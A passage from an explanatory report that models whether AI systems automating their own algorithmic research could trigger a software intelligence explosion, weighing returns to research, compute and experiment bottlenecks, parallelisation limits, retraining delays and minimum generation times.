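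Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably does not yet sustain its own acceleration but could soon. They mention several things that could prevent this, including shortages of computation, a need for better data and political opposition to data centres.

### Whether AI researchers will follow the same pattern

Every estimate of r from historical data is based on research done mostly by people. The returns may be different when AIs do the research, especially if a company runs huge numbers of them.

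METR (2026) compared people and AI agents on the GPT-2 speedrun. It estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then tried to estimate the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become a better investment than agents. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, METR put the horizon between zero and $3,000.

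Agents found some improvements cheaply, but further spending soon produced very little more. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents quickly take the ones within reach and then get stuck. If this pattern is general, running more copies of today's agents would add much less to progress than the historical values of r imply. The evidence is limited, since the agents' results come from a single run on code that people had already improved many times. Better agents may also find improvements that today's agents can't.

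Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the more general objection that, in the Jones law, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test one set of changes before starting on the next.

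In Trammell's model, how well researchers can divide and combine their work limits how many can usefully work at once. Tools for coordinating teams of AI agents raise this limit, but someone also has to develop them. In the past, research effort grew slowly enough that the limit rarely mattered, so historical data provide little evidence about it.

In Trammell's model, therefore, a historical estimate of r below 1 still implies that self-improvement on fixed inputs will not explode, but an estimate above 1 doesn't settle the outcome, which also depends on how fast the limit rises. Automated researchers have some advantages here, because new copies can start with everything that earlier ones have learned. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

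### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. If staff and computation grew together throughout the data, more elaborate statistics can't separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by changing one and holding the other fixed.

In one proposed experiment, a company would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. If teams with small budgets made nearly as much progress, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own training algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would look more promising. A second set of experiments would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the measured progress came from the data. A third would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs keep their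 advantage in larger ones.

Trammell proposes measuring the effect of the number of researchers by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on a problem such as the GPT-2 speedrun for the same length of time. All the groups would start from the same code, so differences in their results would reflect the size of the group rather than the rising difficulty of the problem. The experiment could also measure the benefit of better coordination tools.

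Randomly assigning staff and computing budgets would be expensive for a company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human teams, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. Managers' answers would be subjective, but they would estimate how much extra resources add to progress, which headcounts don't measure.

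Companies could also help by publishing figures they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders can't easily replace this information with their own experiments, because testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes as much computation as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

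## Adding the limits set by experiments and training time

The simple loop includes only the labour of AI researchers and assumes that each improvement helps them immediately. But improving training algorithms also takes a lot of computation for experiments, and a better algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it.

The omitted limits matter because the loop looks close to the threshold even before they are included. Tadepalli fitted the model of efficiency and capability to recent data, then ran simulations that drew the uncertain values at random. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. The central estimates of the returns were 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), against a threshold of 1. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so 49% is too high if either shortage can stop the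 acceleration.

A limit can raise the optimisation power needed for each doubling of efficiency, or reduce the power that the loop supplies. It can also just slow the loop down, which delays an explosion without preventing one.

### Improvements that only work at large scale

Testing ideas on small models takes little compute, but it works only if the results predict how the ideas will perform in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, divides algorithmic improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent improvements help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent improvements help only in large training runs, and do little for small models or even make them worse.

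Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, is compute-dependent. Its value wasn't obvious when it was new in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, but it later became important in large models.

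Josephson's team tried several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, about a ninth the size of the full model. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates the transformer's gain at large scale to be 10 to 50 times, and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to compute-dependent improvements.

The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. The team found modest gains at small scale but trained no large models, so the large-scale figures come from other people's papers. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of calculations, so part of the 3.5 may reflect faster code. The team also left out post-training, which often uses smaller models and many more experiments.

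Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained networks of several sizes. They also extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to much larger training runs:

| Scale | Advantage of the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small networks, lenient target | 7.9 times |
| Small networks, stricter target | 29 times |
| Typical training run of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 times |
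| Typical training run of 2023 (extrapolated, early transformer) | 352 times |

With all the other improvements studied included, the estimated total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360 times for training runs at the 2023 scale, and less than 100 times for small runs. At the smallest scales, algorithms may have improved less over a decade than computer chips did. The 2023 figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments in which the largest transformer had only 29 million weights.

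Most of the smaller changes made to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale tested. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may likewise depend on finding new architectures, which could be hard to recognise. An idea that saves a factor of 100 in a large run may save almost nothing in a small one, so a researcher who tests it only on small models will probably drop it.

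Larger tests use more compute, so a company can run fewer of them. Suppose it has enough compute for either 10,000 small tests or 100 tests that are each 100 times as large. If one idea in 35 works, as in Karpathy's autoresearch session, the small tests would find about 286 improvements and the large ones about three. The improvements from the large tests would have to be much bigger to make up for the smaller number.

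Scale-dependence therefore raises the optimisation power required. If the scale needed for a useful test stays the same, the optimisation power needed for each improvement rises by the same factor, and r doesn't change. If each new improvement needs a larger test than the last, r falls, and a loop that started above the threshold could drop below it.

### What happens when training runs stop growing

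Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Let T be the computation in a training run. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, so that doubling A is always as good as doubling T. Suppose instead that an algorithm's quality helps only up to the level that the training run can make use of:

*capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T*

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the company has more computation. AI researchers in a self-improvement loop on a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep finding better algorithms without becoming more capable.

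Nobody thinks reality is this extreme, but there are signs that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They treat mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, of sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grow with scale. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

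Forethought's analysis points out that the evidence for a sharp slowdown once computation stops growing could also support the opposite conclusion. If each scale has its own set of possible improvements, a loop that begins with much larger training runs than today's may find many improvements that nobody was able to test before. Large runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. Even a badly written transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale, so discovering the transformer would take less skill now than in 2017.

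Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different stages of the loop. Unexplored improvements at the current scale could make an explosion fast at first, but on fixed chips they would not be replenished as they were used up. Past estimates of r are therefore probably too high for sustained progress on fixed chips, even if they are about right for the early stage.

### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

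Some improvements look better in small tests than in large ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the long-standing default. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and tuned every optimiser carefully.

The papers that introduced the new optimisers often claimed to train models twice as fast, but Wen and colleagues found a speed-up of at most 1.4 times. Much of the difference came from poorly tuned baselines, since adjusting a single setting of AdamW could double its speed on a small model. The speed-up from the fastest group of optimisers, which includes Muon, also fell as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

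A 1.1-fold speed-up saves about 9% of the training computation, which is still worth having when a training run costs many millions of dollars. Kimi K2's developers evidently found Muon worthwhile at a much larger scale. But someone who had tested Muon only on the smallest model would have expected to save 29%.

Tests that use little computation can mislead in other ways. Muon was the best optimiser when models trained on a standard amount of text, but two others beat it when the models trained on eight times as much. The ranking of the optimisers also changed late in training, so a researcher who stopped the runs early to save computation could have picked the wrong optimiser.

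Careful researchers can disagree about which optimiser is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, were far ahead of the rest at its larger scale. Wen and colleagues, who found Muon clearly better than MARS, suggest that the results differ mainly because of how much text each training step used. The benchmark's most thorough tests used much less text per step, which favours methods that average out noise. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many chips the researchers have.

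These cases make it hard to rely on AI agents running thousands of five-minute experiments. The agents may reject improvements that work only at large scale and keep ones that fade as scale increases. Testing each idea at several scales helps with both problems, but every added test uses computation that could have gone to another idea.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Whether they do twice as much research depends on how well labour can replace experiments. More researchers could design each experiment and analyse its results more carefully, but eventually they would all be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

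Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and total research effort reaches a maximum. At 1 or above, enough labour can raise research effort without limit. If labour and experiments start out equally important and the number of experiments stays fixed, research effort rises as follows:

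| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | Unlimited |

The middle column is close to an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. An elasticity of 0.83 gives much the same results as an elasticity of 1 until labour has increased a hundredfold or more, so we may not be able to tell from early experience with AI researchers which is right.

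A maximum of this kind limits optimisation power, but difficulty keeps rising after the loop reaches it. If r is 1.3 and λ is 1, the effort needed for steady progress rises 1.7-fold with each doubling of A. With a 30-fold boost, progress would therefore fall back to its original pace after a little over six doublings. If that original pace were the recent threefold a year and the whole boost arrived at once, those doublings would take about 14 months instead of four years, with progress slowing from the start.

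### Why the evidence on substitution is inconclusive

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Companies do this when computation can readily replace labour, and the estimate was 2.58.

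Whitfill and Wu then instead counted experiments as the number of training runs on the scale of a leading model that a company could afford. Leading models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. But the number of experiments per employee hardly responded to the price, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is close enough to zero that the difference could be due to chance.

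The first result would readily allow an explosion driven by software, while the second would nearly rule one out unless researchers found a way to do without large experiments. Whitfill and Wu considered the second more plausible but changed their minds only modestly, with good reason. They had a figure for how computation was split between research and training for only one company in one year, and applied that split to every company and year. This in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which may have largely determined the second result. Their staff numbers also included people who did no research.

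The first estimate is more relevant if small experiments predict what will happen in large ones, because then the total amount of computation matters. The second is more relevant if researchers have to test ideas close to full scale. The findings on the transformer and on optimisers favour the second estimate, but they don't establish how close to full scale a test has to be.

### Getting more out of each experiment

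People who expect a software explosion have several replies. One is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If A doubles, researchers can train a test model to a given level with half the computation, so the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles total research effort whatever the elasticity, so the simple loop works as before.

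This reply is strong if experiments only need to reach a fixed level of performance, but it fails if they need to use a fixed share of the computation in a leading training run. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips that keeps its main training runs the same size can run only the same number of experiments, however good its algorithms become. It could run more by making its main runs smaller, but it would then be using efficiency gains to train equally capable models with less computation instead of training better ones.

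Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world now carries out fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments have grown enormously. An experiment on hundreds of high-end chips is small next to a full training run but much larger than anything most researchers could afford a few years ago. Experiments of this size may be large enough to identify compute-dependent improvements. If so, a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips could keep making progress for some time.

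The Chinese company DeepSeek made progress with limited hardware. Josephson reports that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a great deal of computation.

AI researchers might also choose better experiments. If better judgement raised the share of ideas that worked from one in 35 to one in ten, the same number of tests would yield 3.5 times as many improvements. The table above doesn't include this effect, because it assumes that the extra labour is no better than the old. This is probably the most important reply, because AI systems may improve at research judgement for reasons unrelated to the number of copies. In the controlled experiments, agents almost never changed a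 failing strategy, which suggests that their judgement still needed to improve a lot in early 2026, although abilities have risen quickly since.

### Limits to working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would remain, for two reasons. Some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier steps to finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and learn from each other's results.

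Some of the search has to be sequential, with early results guiding later experiments, because there are too many possible models to try all at once. If a model had ten trillion weights and each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in any reasonable multiple of the age of the universe.

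Trammell therefore sets useful research effort equal to the research resources available or the amount that current methods can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one way to raise the amount that can be coordinated. Trammell expects that automation could raise this amount a great deal at first, though it would still be finite.

With r at 1.3 and λ at 1, the outcome depends on how much the ceiling on coordinated effort rises each time A doubles:

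| Rise in the ceiling when A doubles | Result once the ceiling matters |
|---|---|
| 2 times or more | Progress accelerates as in the simple loop |
| Between 1.7 and 2 times | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 1.7 times | Progress is exponential |
| Less than 1.7 times | Progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. Any effort above the ceiling is wasted, so the ceiling limits the optimisation power supplied and can stop an explosion even if r is well above 1.

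Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so there is no direct evidence on how tight the limit would be.

### Training each new model from scratch

Even if research were instantaneous, developers would still have to train the next model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, estimates how much this training would delay an intelligence explosion. The estimate starts when AI has fully automated AI research and algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as today.

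A simple calculation suggests that retraining delays acceleration only slightly. On Davidson's central assumptions, and ignoring retraining, A has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to train an equally good model in half the time, which uses one more doubling of efficiency. With six doublings instead of five, acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where the pace of research doubles every time A doubles, retraining raises the number of doublings from one to two, so the delay is proportionally much larger.

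This calculation assumes that training runs have already become much shorter by the time research is fully automated. Davidson's second model instead begins with a long training run. Half the company's computation then goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the next model. The table gives the number of months until A becomes infinite in the model:

| Doublings of A needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
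|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If λ is 1, the top row corresponds to an r of 1.3 and the bottom row to an r of 3. With a first run of 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. With a first run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long. Some of the delay comes from sharing the chips between research and training, which reduces the optimisation power supplied. Most of the difference between the two cases must come from the length of the first run, because the chips are shared in both.

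Retraining mainly affects the speed of progress. In all of Davidson's scenarios, progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates with it. The difference in speed could matter a great deal, since 27 months gives a company or government much more time to react than eight. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or AI can improve a lot without a new training run.

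The second exception matters because better scaffolds, more efficient ways to run finished models and some kinds of post-training can raise productivity within days or weeks. They probably can't sustain an explosion by themselves, but they could keep it going between training runs. However, Davidson's model lets training runs keep getting shorter as algorithms improve. If the steps in a run can't be compressed, as Trammell argues, the delay would be longer than the table shows.

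### If the loop can't get faster

Ord shows that if each cycle of the loop takes a fixed time, growth can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement from each cycle. Only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

Suppose that each trip adds A² to A. A continuous model with the same rule, starting at 1, reaches infinity in the time of a single trip. With separate trips, A goes:

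| Trips completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

Each value is roughly the square of the one before, so A grows double-exponentially. This is extremely fast, but it never reaches infinity.

The same thing happens to the simple loop with r at 1.3 and λ at 1. With a fixed generation time, the number of doublings per trip eventually grows by about 23% from one trip to the next. This is the pattern described as an obstacle in the double-exponential claim. A fixed generation time doesn't prevent this growth or change the threshold for acceleration. It only limits speed, so a loop above the threshold would settle into double-exponential growth instead of something even faster.

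Infinite growth becomes possible again if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first trip takes one year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and so on, infinitely many trips fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each trip adds only a fixed amount. If the times instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and A stays finite at every date no matter how much each trip adds. Ord concludes that the shrinking generation time, more than the size of the improvements, makes infinite growth possible.

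The generation time almost certainly has a minimum. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but training takes months and new chip-making technology can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also made progress.

Growth may still be very fast even if trips have a minimum length. Suppose that each trip doubles A, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later trip is 20% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum, A would become infinite after five years. With a minimum of one month, A would have doubled 12 times after about four years and eight months, and would then keep doubling every month, which is ordinary exponential growth at about 4,000-fold a year.

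Ord considers it plausible that progress will be exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers, and then accelerate as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much faster pace, then level off as algorithms approach their limits. Ord suggests that regulators could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. This seems sensible, because a company could measure the length of a development cycle far more easily than r.

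### A speed limit set by delay

Burtsev derives a related limit for a loop that has just crossed the threshold. When the reproduction number R is above 1, the lead from one small extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle, but no faster than:

*maximum growth rate = ln(R) / τ*

Here τ (tau) is the delay, in years, before an improvement in AI makes later research more productive. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible value. If R is 2, the lead can at most double every half-year, which makes it four times as large after a year. Other combinations give:

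| R | Delay of one year | Delay of half a year | Delay of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.21 times | 1.46 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

The figures are for growth over a year. They apply to the extra lead, not to the AI system's overall capability.

A loop reaches its maximum growth rate only if research between cycles is extremely fast. In one case with R at 1.1 and a delay of half a year, the lead grows by about 7% a year. Making research ten times as fast raises this to 17%, but faster research alone cannot raise it above 21%. Halving the delay would raise that maximum to 46%.

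In Burtsev's model, R doesn't depend on τ, so the delay affects only the loop's speed. A company that wanted to accelerate its loop might therefore gain more from shortening evaluation and training than from adding AI researchers. To slow the loop, a company or government could, for example, require longer tests before an AI system may help to build its successor.
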